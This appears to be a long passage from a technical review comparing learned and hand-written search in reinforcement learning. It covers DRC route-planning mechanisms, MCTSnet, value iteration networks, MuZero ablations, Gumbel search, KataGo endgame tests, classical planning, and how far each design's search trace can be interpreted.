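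The kernels that let a route turn a corner are weaker than those that extend it straight, so the network tries straight lines first. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop routes from growing through the walls. The kernels that extend a route also carry these negative numbers back along it, which erases dead ends and lets alternatives grow. When the researchers changed the negative numbers to positive ones, they blocked this erasure in 85% of tested cases in channels for distant moves and in 49% in channels for roughly the next ten moves. If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers wins.

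The numbers in the network's memory do not encode how long a route is. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed this by planting two unfinished routes in the memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. Normally the network prefers short routes only because it completes them sooner. In a value iteration network, by contrast, the discount factor makes the values depend on distance.

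This account also helped the researchers get the network to solve larger levels. A DRC's output layer fits only the board size used in training, so they replaced it with a probe to test larger boards. The network then solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones because its activations faded along the route. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 allowed it to solve levels up to 25 × 25. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other DRCs that they trained separately.

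### Is it search?

The DRC represents alternative routes and chooses between them piece by piece, without simulating whole board positions or scoring complete plans. This is a kind of search, though it does not closely resemble MCTS. Bush and colleagues describe it as resembling a parallel search in both directions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the DRC does not search, because they could not find a value for each plan and saw no sign that it compared several plans before choosing one. They also found that the benefit of extra computation was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The later discovery of competing routes weakens their conclusion.

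Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the DRC a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They point out that the network's internal criterion differs from the reward it was trained on, which penalizes every step. The term is reasonable if building and selecting routes counts as pursuing a goal. But they also report that the network's internal values only partly resemble Q-values, and that the competition between routes has built-in biases towards some directions.

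Much of the network's behaviour is still unexplained. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the plan for no apparent reason. Most of this work also concerns one design in one game, though Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes a learned parallel search in a recurrent network that finds connections in graphs.

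Finding such a mechanism is also difficult. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents without internet access a trained DRC and asked whether it planned. The agents recovered about 76% of Bush and colleagues' findings. They generally worked out what to probe for, but they struggled to design effective interventions and missed that the network plans in both directions.

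### Does a search-shaped design help or constrain?

Guez, Mirza and colleagues argue that a flexible network can learn a planning procedure suited to its task, so designers need not copy an existing algorithm. The mechanism inside the DRC supports this argument because it can extend a route backward from a target. MCTSnet, TreeQN and value prediction networks cannot do this, since they only simulate forward from the current position. Bush and colleagues suggest that this ability may be why the DRC competes so well with specialised planning designs.

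The DRC still depends on a view of the whole board from above. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction with a simpler recurrent network that stores a single vector c. Each repetition computes

c ← f · c + (1 − f) · I

where I is a newly computed vector and f is a gate that limits how far c changes, as in MCTSnet's backup. But there are no nodes here and no simulator.

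With ten repetitions, this network learned to solve 72% of tasks in a 4 × 5 version of the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. A ResNet with several times as many weights solved 0.3%. The recurrent network also did better than the ResNet in most tests on problems longer than those in training. To check whether extra repetitions merely helped the agent collect better experience, Ghugare and colleagues let an agent with one repetition do all the exploring and trained a second agent on its data. The second agent did far better with five repetitions than with one, so most of the benefit came from the computation itself. Repeating ungated ResNet layers did not help as much, so some structure is useful, though it need not resemble a search.

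The case for built-in search is strongest when experience is limited. The VIN's early lead on the grids is one example, and Thinker, whose agent can try out moves in a learned model, is another. Chung and colleagues report that Thinker solved 88% of Sokoban levels after 20 million frames, compared with 80% for the DRC, and that its lead shrank to two percentage points after 50 million. Thinker needs fewer frames but not necessarily less computation, because it also has to simulate moves. Built-in search doesn't guarantee fast learning, since MuZero solved at most 45% of levels after 50 million frames in the same comparison.

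Results on new layouts also favor built-in structure. D-TSN far outperformed a network without a search on unfamiliar mazes, and MVProp stayed fully reliable on much larger maps. The DRC handled extra boxes well, but its planned routes faded on larger boards until researchers adjusted its weights by hand.

These results are consistent if the benefit of a built-in procedure depends on how well it matches the task. Value iteration matches a grid with one moving agent, so the VIN has much less to learn there, but in Sokoban it imposes an unsuitable representation. With a billion steps of practice, the DRC could learn what its designers had not built in. A cleaner test would train two networks with the same encoder, memory and amount of computation, only one of which has a built-in search. Designers can also combine the two approaches. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement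 learning*, the MuZero agent for Sokoban used a DRC(3,1) as its learned model, and Guez, Mirza and colleagues used a small DRC to guide a conventional tree search on their hardest levels.

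## How learned search compares with fixed search

Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested both a DRC and a conventional tree search on their hardest Sokoban levels. A DRC(9,1) alone solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. They also tested Levin tree search, a hand-written method that prioritizes short move sequences to which a policy network gives high probability. With a small DRC(1,1) as its policy network, it solved 94% of the levels but took ten hours, at least 12 times as long.

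It is hard to say whether the DRC or the search did better. The published figures don't include how many levels the search had solved after 48 minutes. The search also needed an exact simulator, which the DRC did not need. The researchers built the set from levels that another DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts, which puts a similar network at a disadvantage.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

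Most comparisons between learned and fixed search count simulations or expansions, which don't depend on the hardware. But one expansion can take far more computation than another. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) solved Sokoban puzzles with weighted A*, a standard hand-written search, guided by a graph neural network. Their program expanded 207 positions per puzzle on average, about a sixteenth of the 3,298 expanded by an earlier program with the same search rule but a different network. Yet both programs took about 22 seconds per puzzle.

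Computing time is closer to what a user cares about, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Training data also matter, because a learned search may have had a teacher or labels that the fixed search never received. The most important condition is the knowledge given to the fixed search, because its results depend heavily on the networks that score its leaves and suggest its moves. If only the learned search has a policy network, for example, the comparison measures the benefit of that network along with the benefit of learned control.

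### MCTSnet against MCTS

The main evidence for learned control comes from Guez and colleagues, who compared MCTSnet with several versions of ordinary MCTS in Sokoban, all using the same exact simulator.

| Program | Trained parts | Simulations per move | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS with UCT | Value network | 25 | about 30% |
| MCTS with a PUCT-like rule | Value network and policy prior | 25 | about 65% |
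| MCTSnet | Evaluation, selection, backup and readout | 25 | 84% |
| MCTS with UCT | Value network | about 500 | about 84% |
| MCTS that supplied the training moves | Value network | about 2,000 | about 92% |

With 25 simulations each, MCTSnet leads the basic fixed search by 54 percentage points. Adding a policy prior to the fixed search narrows the gap to 19 points without any learned control. Those 19 points are a better estimate of what MCTSnet gained from its vectors, learned backups and learned selection, although its training on the teacher's moves probably accounts for some of them.

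The table leaves out the simulations used to produce MCTSnet's training data. MCTSnet learned from about 16 million moves, and the teacher ran about 2,000 simulations for each, or about 32 billion in total. In play, MCTSnet saves about 475 simulations per move over a basic search of equal strength. It would have to play about 67 million moves, or more than a million levels, to save as many simulations as the teacher used, even without counting its own training. The training could still be worthwhile for a program that many people use or one that has to move quickly.

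MCTSnet scored 84%, below its teacher's 92%. The teacher's figure comes from the training levels and MCTSnet's from random levels during training, but the same generator produced both sets, so the difference is probably real. Guez and colleagues nevertheless suggested that learned search might eventually replace hand-written search, because MCTSnet had beaten a standard MCTS that used over ten times as much computation. They acknowledged that they had tested only small searches.

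### Exact planning with the wrong model

In other comparisons, the fixed planner is an exact algorithm, and the outcome depends on the information the planner is given. Oh and colleagues compared their value prediction network, VPN(5), with an exhaustive search for the best route in the Collect maze. This search assumes that goals don't move and that every option works as intended.

| Agent | Deterministic maze | Stochastic maze | Stochastic, fewer goals | Stochastic, more walls |
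|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest goal | 8.61 | 7.58 | 4.48 | 7.04 |
| Exhaustive search | 9.71 | 7.64 | 4.36 | 7.22 |
| DQN (no planning) | 8.66 | 7.85 | 4.11 | 6.72 |
| VPN(5) | 9.29 | 8.11 | 4.45 | 7.46 |

In the deterministic maze, the assumption is true, and no agent can beat the exhaustive search on average. VPN(5) achieves about 60% of the possible improvement over always heading for the nearest goal. In the stochastic maze, where the goals move randomly, the exhaustive search scores 0.47 points less than VPN(5). It also scores less than the DQN, which does no planning. The exhaustive search loses because its model is wrong, so this result isn't evidence that VPN's way of searching is better. The right comparison would be a hand-written search that accounts for the random movement, but Oh and colleagues did not include one.

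VPN(5) also loses its clear lead when the stochastic maze contains fewer goals than in training. It scores 4.45, while the simple rule of going to the nearest goal scores 4.48. Planning far ahead probably helps little when there are few goals and all of them move.

"Value Iteration Networks" makes a similar comparison using photographs of Mars. A value iteration network received an overhead image of 128 × 128 pixels and had to find a route across a 16 × 16 grid without entering a cell with a slope of 10 degrees or more. The images contained no elevation data, so the network had to infer steepness from the appearance of the ground. It succeeded in 84.8% of cases. A conventional planner succeeded in 90.3% when given a map from an ordinary image classifier trained to detect obstacles.

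The conventional planner had better training data, because its classifier learned from the true position of every obstacle, while the VIN learned only from examples of shortest paths. The 5.5-point gap is therefore due to the VIN's lack of obstacle labels, perhaps combined with errors in its planning. Where such labels exist, it is better to train a detector and use a standard algorithm for planning. The VIN is useful where people can demonstrate good routes but cannot easily label what makes other routes bad.

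### Training the knowledge together with the search

D-TSN, the network that expands one leaf at a time, allows a more controlled comparison. Its designers also trained the same modules separately, without running a search, and then used them in an ordinary best-first search. Both programs learned from the same recorded episodes and follow a hand-written expansion rule. The table shows their success rates in mazes with one exit when the search ran longer than the ten expansions used in D-TSN's training.

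| Expansions | D-TSN | Separately trained modules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 80.4% |

More search helps D-TSN slightly but harms the separately trained search, whose failure rate rises from 13.1% to 19.6%. The same happens in the familiar mazes with two exits, where D-TSN's success rate rises from 99.0% to 99.7% and that of the separately trained search falls from 93.2% to 89.5%. A likely reason is that a longer search reaches more states that the model predicts badly, which D-TSN learned to avoid during training.

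On the 16 Procgen games, the separately trained search scored 0.11 standard deviations above a network without search, compared with 0.31 for D-TSN. It did slightly better than D-TSN in Climber and Maze but much worse in BigFish, where it scored 14.5 and the network without search scored 21.5.

These results show that a fixed search can become much more reliable if its model and values are trained for use in that search. They support end-to-end training but provide little evidence about learned control.

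### How much search helps at all

If search contributes little to a program's performance, a better way of searching can't contribute much either. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, measures how much search contributes in MuZero, which searches with hand-written rules over a learned model. MuZero uses search to produce the targets from which its policy network learns, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in final play. The researchers switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks: Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, three Pac-Man and Atari games, and three simulated control problems.

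| Targets from deep search | Moves in training from search | Moves in final play from search | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

A score of 0% corresponds to an untrained network and 100% to the full MuZero. Even the agent in the first row does some planning, because it looks one step ahead to compute its training targets. Most of the benefit of search comes during training. An agent that trains with search but then plays directly from its policy network keeps about 90% of the full score. Search during final play was essential only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum.

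Deep trees were rarely necessary either. Limiting the search to two moves ahead during training still produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees helped there. Hamrick and colleagues also replaced PUCT below the root with simple sampling from the policy network. This made a difference only in Go, so the selection rule deep in the tree, which MCTSnet was designed to learn, hardly mattered in the other seven tasks.

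Giving trained agents more simulations per move did not reliably improve their play. The researchers tested up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go. At 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, probably because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing that model with the real simulator removed this problem but raised scores by a median of only about two points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also provided hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

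Replacing one fixed search with another can hurt a trained agent. In the same experiments, performance collapsed when breadth-first search replaced MCTS, even with the real simulator. This version of Sokoban has five actions, so with five expansions the agent tries each action once and takes the one that leads to the highest value. This agent did much worse than one that just followed the policy network. The value network was apparently less accurate after moves that the agent would never make, and the policy prior keeps MCTS from trying most of those moves.

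*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari scores without deep search. It trains a model alongside the policy but uses it mainly to improve what the network learns. The agent acts directly from its policy network and runs about as fast as agents without a model. Atari is therefore a poor test of the advantages of any particular search procedure, learned or hand-coded. Go and puzzles that remain difficult after long training are better tests.

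### Better rules for small searches

Hand-written search has also improved since MCTSnet. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez et al., 2022) revised AlphaZero's search rules for use with few simulations, the setting in which MCTSnet had beaten ordinary MCTS.

A search should choose moves that are at least as good, on average, as those of the policy network that guides it. AlphaZero's rules don't guarantee this. Suppose three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Picking a move at random with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves finds that both are worth 0 and plays one of them, which is worse than not searching. Training would then teach the policy network to imitate this worse choice.

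The remedy is to sample the moves to be tried. The program draws a random number g(a) for each move from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability, and tries the n moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing n different moves according to the policy. After finding their values q(a), it plays the move with the highest

g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the winner would be a move sampled from the policy network. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the winner only to a move with a higher value, so the result can't be worse on average, provided the values are correct. In the example, the good move is among the two samples with a probability of about 0.49. If σ gives values enough weight, the program therefore earns 0.49 instead of 0 or 0.2.

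Real searches have noisy values and have to visit promising moves more than once. Danihelka and colleagues noted that PUCT is unsuited to allocating these visits at the root, because the theory behind it aims for good total results across all the simulations, when only the final choice of move matters. They replaced it there with sequential halving, which divides the simulations into equal phases and discards half of the remaining moves after each one. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, each of the four phases has 50 simulations. Every move gets about 3 visits in the first phase, and the surviving 8, 4 and 2 moves get about 6, 12 and 25 more visits each in the later phases.

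Below the root, the program first combines the policy network with the values found so far into an improved policy π′. It then takes the action with the highest

π′(a) − N(a) / (1 + Σ N(b))

which is the action whose share of the visits lags furthest behind its probability under π′. This rule is deterministic, so it adds no noise to the values that the search passes upward.

With these changes, AlphaZero and MuZero matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and played significantly better than before with few simulations. In 9 × 9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues trained agents with as few as two simulations per move. With many simulations, the old rules already worked well and the new ones made little difference.

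This weakens the case for MCTSnet, because better hand-written rules could have achieved part of its gain over fixed search, though it is unclear how much. The Gumbel method helps most when there are fewer simulations than moves, as in full-size Go, where a player can have 362 moves to choose from. Sokoban has four, so 25 simulations are enough to try each move several times, and the improvement might be small. Danihelka and colleagues did not test their method on Sokoban.

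### Chess and Go programs

The strongest game programs adopted AlphaZero's idea of learned evaluation but kept their hand-written search. Danihelka and colleagues describe this change in chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built to reproduce AlphaZero's results, won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019. Soon afterwards, all the top-rated conventional engines replaced their hand-written evaluation functions with small neural networks that can update their output quickly after each move, but kept their search algorithms. A fast network suits these engines because they examine far more positions than AlphaZero does.

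In Go, the strongest open-source program is KataGo, which extends AlphaZero's method with improved training and some knowledge specific to the game. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares it with perfect play in endgame puzzles. Like KataGo's search, the exact solver used in the comparison is hand-written, but it splits the board into separate local fights, solves each one, and then determines which is most urgent. This works only if secure stones separate the fights, so the solver can't play a normal game of Go.

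On 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, a strong KataGo network found a correct move in 58.2% of cases without search and in 73.6% with a search of 100 visits. For a much weaker network, the same search raised the rate only from 40% to 43.6%. Even with 102,400 visits, the weak network reached only about 60%, roughly what the strong network achieved without search.

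With the strong network, longer searches helped at first and then made the results worse. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo sent almost all its visits to a losing move after 25,600 simulations. In another, it found a winning move with a moderate search but switched to a losing one as the search continued. The network's estimated chance of winning stayed high for the losing moves throughout, so its estimates did not distinguish them from the winning ones. A more refined selection rule would probably not have helped much, because it would have relied on the same misleading values.

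Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the exact solver from positions that KataGo could win with correct play. With 500 visits per move, KataGo won 90.8% of the games in one set and all of the games in an easier set. The games it failed to win were endgames that a specialised algorithm solves completely. A suitable hand-written search can therefore still beat a learned evaluation, provided people have found a way to divide the problem into parts.

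### Best-first search in classical planning

Classical planning deals with puzzles and logistics problems in which the program has an exact description of the rules and needs a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The usual method is best-first search, which D-TSN also builds on. Weighted A*, for example, always expands the position with the lowest

g + w · h

where g is the number of steps taken so far, h is an estimate of the steps remaining, and w is a weight greater than 1. Unlike MCTS, it normally finds a complete solution before the program makes a move.

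Aichmüller and colleagues kept this rule fixed, with w = 2, and trained only the estimate. Their program learns without a teacher. It starts with an untrained network and searches for solutions to the training puzzles. The steps on each successful path, and any dead ends, become training data for the network, which then guides the next searches.

The program solved all 1,000 Sokoban puzzles in a test set of the size used for MCTSnet. When it skipped the search and followed the network's preferred move at each step, it solved only 681. So search still matters in Sokoban, at least for this network, and a fixed search rule was enough to solve all the test puzzles. The comparison with MCTSnet's 84% is only approximate, since the puzzles and the training differ. But the fixed search does not appear to have needed more simulation than MCTSnet. MCTSnet runs 25 simulations for every move, or 1,000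 for a level that takes 40 moves, while weighted A* expanded 207 positions for an entire puzzle.

LAMA, a planner with no learned parts, also solved all 1,000 puzzles. It expanded about 3,150 positions per puzzle, and its solutions were longer, averaging 52 steps compared with 36. A program that has the exact rules and time to search before it moves therefore does not need learning to solve Sokoban at this size. The game remains a useful test for agents such as the DRC, which have to work out the rules from experience.

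Results on larger problems are mixed. The 2023 International Planning Competition included ten kinds of problem whose test versions were much larger than the training versions. Sokoban levels, for example, grew from 11 × 11 squares in training to 99 × 99 in the test. The table gives the share of test problems solved for four of the ten kinds.

| Problem | Trained network without search | Weighted A* with the network | LAMA | AlphaZero-style training |
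|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 100% | 79% | 61% | 31% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% | 0% |
| Satellite (scheduling observations) | 61% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Spanner (collecting and using tools) | 100% | 27% | 33% | 73% |

The last column shows results for the same type of network, trained on data that Aichmüller and colleagues generated with MCTS. Tested without search, the resulting policies solved at most 31% of the problems of each kind except Spanner. MCTS seems poorly suited to puzzles with a single distant goal, because nearly all simulations end without reward. The researchers acknowledge that larger searches or newer versions of AlphaZero might do better.

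Adding weighted A* to the trained network worsened results in Blocksworld, Satellite and Spanner. One reason is that the test problems offer so many actions that the search runs out of time or expansions. Aichmüller and colleagues also found that weighted A* has to compare positions from all over the tree, but the network's scores for different positions are not comparable on problems much larger than those in training. The network is good at ranking the actions within one position, which is all it needs to play without search. Breadth-first search similarly harmed MuZero's performance because it relied on values where they were inaccurate.

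The method can also fail completely, as it did on the 24-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 5 × 5 frame. The program never found a first solution during training, so its network had nothing to learn from, and it solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles. An older system, also based on weighted A*, solved all of them because it increased its search limit after each failure.

The result again depends on whether search is measured in expansions or computing time. In PushWorld, a puzzle like Sokoban with irregularly shaped blocks, the learned program needed about one-thirtieth as many expansions as LAMA on the harder levels. But LAMA solved 60 of those levels, while the learned program solved 48, and LAMA took 41 seconds on average, compared with 576 for the learned program.

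### Fixed trees over world models

Hand-written trees have also returned in robotics, where the model is often a large network that predicts what a camera will see. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds such a tree to existing reinforcement learning methods for a robot arm. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts the next state for each, and this repeats to a fixed depth. At every node below the root, the program averages the Q-network's direct estimate of the value with the estimate obtained by looking further ahead. Value prediction networks combined their estimates in much the same way nine years earlier.

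The method, called QWM, keeps only the best few paths at each level. It resembles best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models in which a program generates several answers and a scorer picks the best one. Unlike best-of-N sampling, QWM simulates what each candidate leads to before choosing.

QWM uses search only to choose actions. The policy and the Q-network learn only from what happens in the real environment, so errors in the world model don't enter their training. In simulated tasks such as placing a can, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging up a tool, QWM learned faster than the methods it was built on, with the greatest gains in the harder tasks. On the tasks with camera images, the predictions came from an adapted video generator, and Dong and colleagues had enough compute to run the search only while collecting training data. The search still improved the results overall.

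A depth of two generally worked best. Looking one step ahead often gave too little information to separate the candidates, while prediction errors made deep trees unreliable. The best results also came from a discount of 0.2 per level, which gives a state two steps ahead only 4% of the weight of the present one, before averaging reduces its influence further. The number of paths kept at each level made little difference. A learned rule for choosing among the branches would have little to improve in a tree this small, where the main limits are the quality of the predictions and the time needed to compute them.

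## What can no longer be read from the search when its control is learned

Solve rates leave out one advantage of hand-written search control, which is that people can check it. An ordinary tree search can keep a search trace, a record of the positions it visited, the scores it assigned and the reason for each choice. When training replaces the control rules, parts of this record disappear or lose their meaning. The loss differs between designs, so it helps to divide transparency into six questions about a single move:

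1. Which futures did the program examine?
2. What value did it give each of them?
3. Why did it explore one further than another?
4. Why did it stop?
5. Did the choice of move depend on the search?
6. What would more computing time have changed?

### One Sokoban move under MCTS

Suppose the player in a Sokoban level stands to the left of a box. Pushing the box right moves it towards a target, but also into a narrow passage where it may block another box. Walking up starts a detour that would let the player push the box from a different side. The only reward is 1 point for solving the level, discounted slightly for each step. An MCTS program using UCT, with c = 0.5 and 25 simulations, might end with these figures at the root:

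| Move | Visits | Average value | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (detour) | 12 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Right (push) | 6 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Left | 3 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Down | 3 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The visits add up to 24 because the first simulation only evaluates the root. The program goes up, since that move has the most visits.

The trace contains 25 positions, and an observer can draw each as a board. The average values are in points of reward, and the observer can follow them down the tree, for instance to the position where the box blocks the passage. The selection formula explains the distribution of visits and shows how close the alternatives came. If the push had averaged 0.52 instead of 0.50, the next simulation would have tried it. The search stopped because it had used up its budget. The program reads the move directly from the visit counts, so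 the choice depended on the search.

### What UCT guarantees

The sixth question is harder to answer, even for MCTS. Kocsis and Szepesvári's 2006 proof that UCT eventually converges to the value of perfect play is incomplete, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Plaat credits the 2006 paper with guaranteeing this convergence.

UCT's bonus comes from the theory of slot machines whose payouts follow a fixed distribution. But the payout of a move near the root of a tree is whatever the search below it returns, which changes as the search finds better replies. The 2006 argument for UCT needed the probability of large deviations to shrink exponentially, and showed this using an independence condition that does not hold in a tree.

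Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a modified rule. They replaced UCT's bonus with one proportional to

N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2)

This bonus grows faster than a logarithm as the node collects visits, so the search returns to neglected moves more often. After n simulations, the expected value estimate at the root differs from the true optimal value by at most

γ^H · ε₀ + C / sqrt(n)

where H is the depth of the search, ε₀ is the largest error in the leaf values and C is a constant. The theorem requires a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, moves with certain outcomes, a discount factor below 1, a fixed search depth and suitable constants in the bonus. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites later work that extends the analysis to moves with random outcomes.

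More simulations shrink only the second term. With γ = 0.95, a depth of 10 and leaf values that are wrong by up to 0.2, the estimate could stay wrong by 0.12 however long the search runs. The theorem also doesn't cover many practical programs, because they use UCT's original bonus, let the tree grow unevenly or set γ to 1. (Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero's bonus is closer in form to theirs than to UCT's.) Even without a guarantee, an observer can run the same search for longer and compare the new averages with the old ones, because both still measure the same thing.

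### The same move under MCTSnet

With 25 simulations, MCTSnet would also visit 25 real positions and stop for the same reason. An observer could draw its tree just as easily. But each node would hold a vector of 128 numbers instead of an average, and training doesn't tie any of these numbers to the chance of solving the level.

The readout network can partly substitute for values, because it can turn the root's vector into move probabilities after any simulation. An observer might find that the probability of going up rose from 0.30 to 0.65 after the fourteenth simulation, and identify an influential discovery by looking up the position that simulation reached. However, these probabilities don't show how good a position is. The readout may assign a 90% probability to the teacher going up in a level that is nearly solved or in one that is already lost. It would also be less reliable at other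 nodes, because training only checks its output at the root.

The selection rule can be partly broken down. In the version with a policy prior, one term in each move's score comes from the prior and another comes from the vectors. If the second term has a weight of 1 and falls from 1 to −2 for the push after a simulation, the push's odds relative to any other move fall by a factor of about 20, so something in the network's computation evidently counted against it. But the observer can't tell whether that was the blocked passage, the length of the route or some irrelevant feature of the position. The observer also can't say simply what would have changed the choice, as the average of 0.52 makes possible in MCTS.

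The final move also does not have to follow from what the search found. The gate in the backup network can exclude a subtree, so a simulation could reach an excellent position without affecting the move. The sham-simulator experiment by Guez and colleagues showed that simulations help on average, but not whether they mattered for a particular move. One possible check is to repeat the search many times from the same position, since MCTSnet chooses its paths at random. If very different trees always produced the same move with similar probabilities, the details of any one tree probably mattered little.

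The effect of more computing time is unknown, because Guez and colleagues always tested a network with the same number of simulations used to train it. A network trained with 25 simulations and run for 100 would update its root vector far more times than it did in training.

### TreeQN, VIN and the DRC

The table compares these two traces with what an observer could learn from TreeQN, a value iteration network (VIN) and the DRC, which has no built-in search.

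| Question | MCTS | MCTSnet | TreeQN | VIN | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures examined | Real positions | Real positions | All move sequences to a fixed depth, as abstract states | None individually; it updates every map cell | Routes, if researchers can find them |
| Their values | Average returns | Vectors without units | Predicted rewards and values, only partly checked | A map in learned units | No clear value for each plan |
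| Why one went further | Formula | Trained network | No selection | No selection | Competition between routes |
| Why it stopped | Fixed budget | Fixed budget | Fixed depth | Fixed number of repetitions | Fixed computation per move, but the agent can delay |
| Did the move depend on it? | Yes | On average; unclear for one move | Yes, but perhaps not as look-ahead | Yes | Often, as edits to its memory show |
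| Effect of more time | Better averages, with a limited guarantee | Untested | Untested | Values spread further, without a guarantee | A small gain, then a slight decline |

TreeQN's trace is easy to misread. At depth 3, the tree has a node for "up, right, right" with a predicted value, but an observer can't tell whether the node's vector represents the board after those moves. Farquhar and colleagues informally tried training TreeQN with a decoder that reconstructs observations, and it performed poorly. They concluded that the learned trees had limited interpretability, partly because the agents often did not follow the highest-valued branches. They also noted that end-to-end training makes the parts useful for planning only if the planning works the same way as in training. Adding a fourth level after training would break this condition.

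The VIN's reward and value maps can be plotted, which makes it the easiest of the learned designs to read in a navigation task. In the Sokoban example, however, a map with one value per square would not show that one box was about to block another.

### Fixed search can be opaque too

MCTS is often less transparent than the comparison so far suggests, because the numbers in its trace may come from a trained network. The trace can show that the blocked passage received a score of 0.1, but not why. If the value network had wrongly given it 0.7, the trace would look just as orderly. KataGo's searches went wrong in this way when its network kept overrating losing moves. MuZero's traces may also contain positions that could never occur in the game.

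The cause of a bad move is easier to locate when the search's control is fixed. An observer who suspects a leaf value can replace it, replay the search and see whether the move changes. The same test works for a suspicious prior or a small budget. In MCTSnet, a bad move could come from the embedding, selection, backup or readout network. Training adjusts all four together, so each may compensate for errors in the others, and replacing one with a more accurate network could make the whole system worse.

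Researchers can recover some of what training hides, such as the plans in DRCs. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested their interpretation of the DRC by changing individual channels and counting how often the agent made the intended move instead of its original one. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than with the earlier probes. Editing those for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2%, more than twice as often as with the probes. The researchers attribute the improvement to the probes' use of channels that were merely correlated with the plan, which means a probe can predict a decision accurately without identifying what causes it.

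Success rates were almost 100% for channels that store only the next move, but changing those is close to changing the output itself. Researchers also had to inspect every channel of a fairly small network by hand. MCTSnet might be easier to study, because each of its vectors belongs to a known position. Researchers could use an exact solver to label these positions as solvable or lost, then test whether the vectors contain that information and whether changing it affects the search. Guez and colleagues did not examine what the vectors contain.

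### Learned rules written as code

Learned control can also be readable from the start. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to write search rules in C++. The rules cover selection, backup, the use of simulations at the root, the final choice of move and the coordination of parallel searches. An evolutionary program repeatedly chose a promising version, prompted the language model to modify it and tested the result on a set of 50 games.

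Li and colleagues compared each candidate with ordinary PUCT, giving both the same knowledge of the game. If PUCT earns 0.2 on average, the candidate earns 0.6 and the highest possible payoff is 1, the candidate scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap between PUCT's payoff and the maximum. This comparison is possible because the search rules and the game knowledge are separate modules.

They then compared the best rules from five evolutionary runs with 15 established versions of MCTS, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. On average, the new rules ranked above PUCT in 62% of the 19 games that the evolution had not used, and in 70% of 360 machine-generated games. In the setting most like AlphaZero, where trained networks supplied the values and priors for 17 games, the figure was 53%, too close to half to count as an advantage.

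One of the evolved programs, BIFV-MCTS, multiplies PUCT's exploration constant by

1 + 0.05 · ln(number of available moves)

The factor is 1.07 for Sokoban's four moves and 1.29 for the 362 possible moves in full-size Go. A reader can see that the program explores more when it has more options, and by how much. For a move it has not tried, it uses the provisional value

Q₀ − sqrt(1 − P(s,a)) · (0.1 + 0.4 · N(s) / (100 + N(s)))

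where Q₀ stands for a neutral result and P(s,a) is the policy prior. A move with a prior of 0.5 starts about 0.07 below neutral and falls to 0.21 below after 100 visits to the node. If the program never tries the move, the observer can calculate why.

Another run changed the backup rule. The usual rule gives each new result a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier results. The evolved rule uses (n + 1)^(−0.82), which gives the tenth result a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.10. Later results count for more, which makes sense because the search below the node has improved by then. MCTSnet's gate could have learned a similar rule, but finding it would require experiments on the network.

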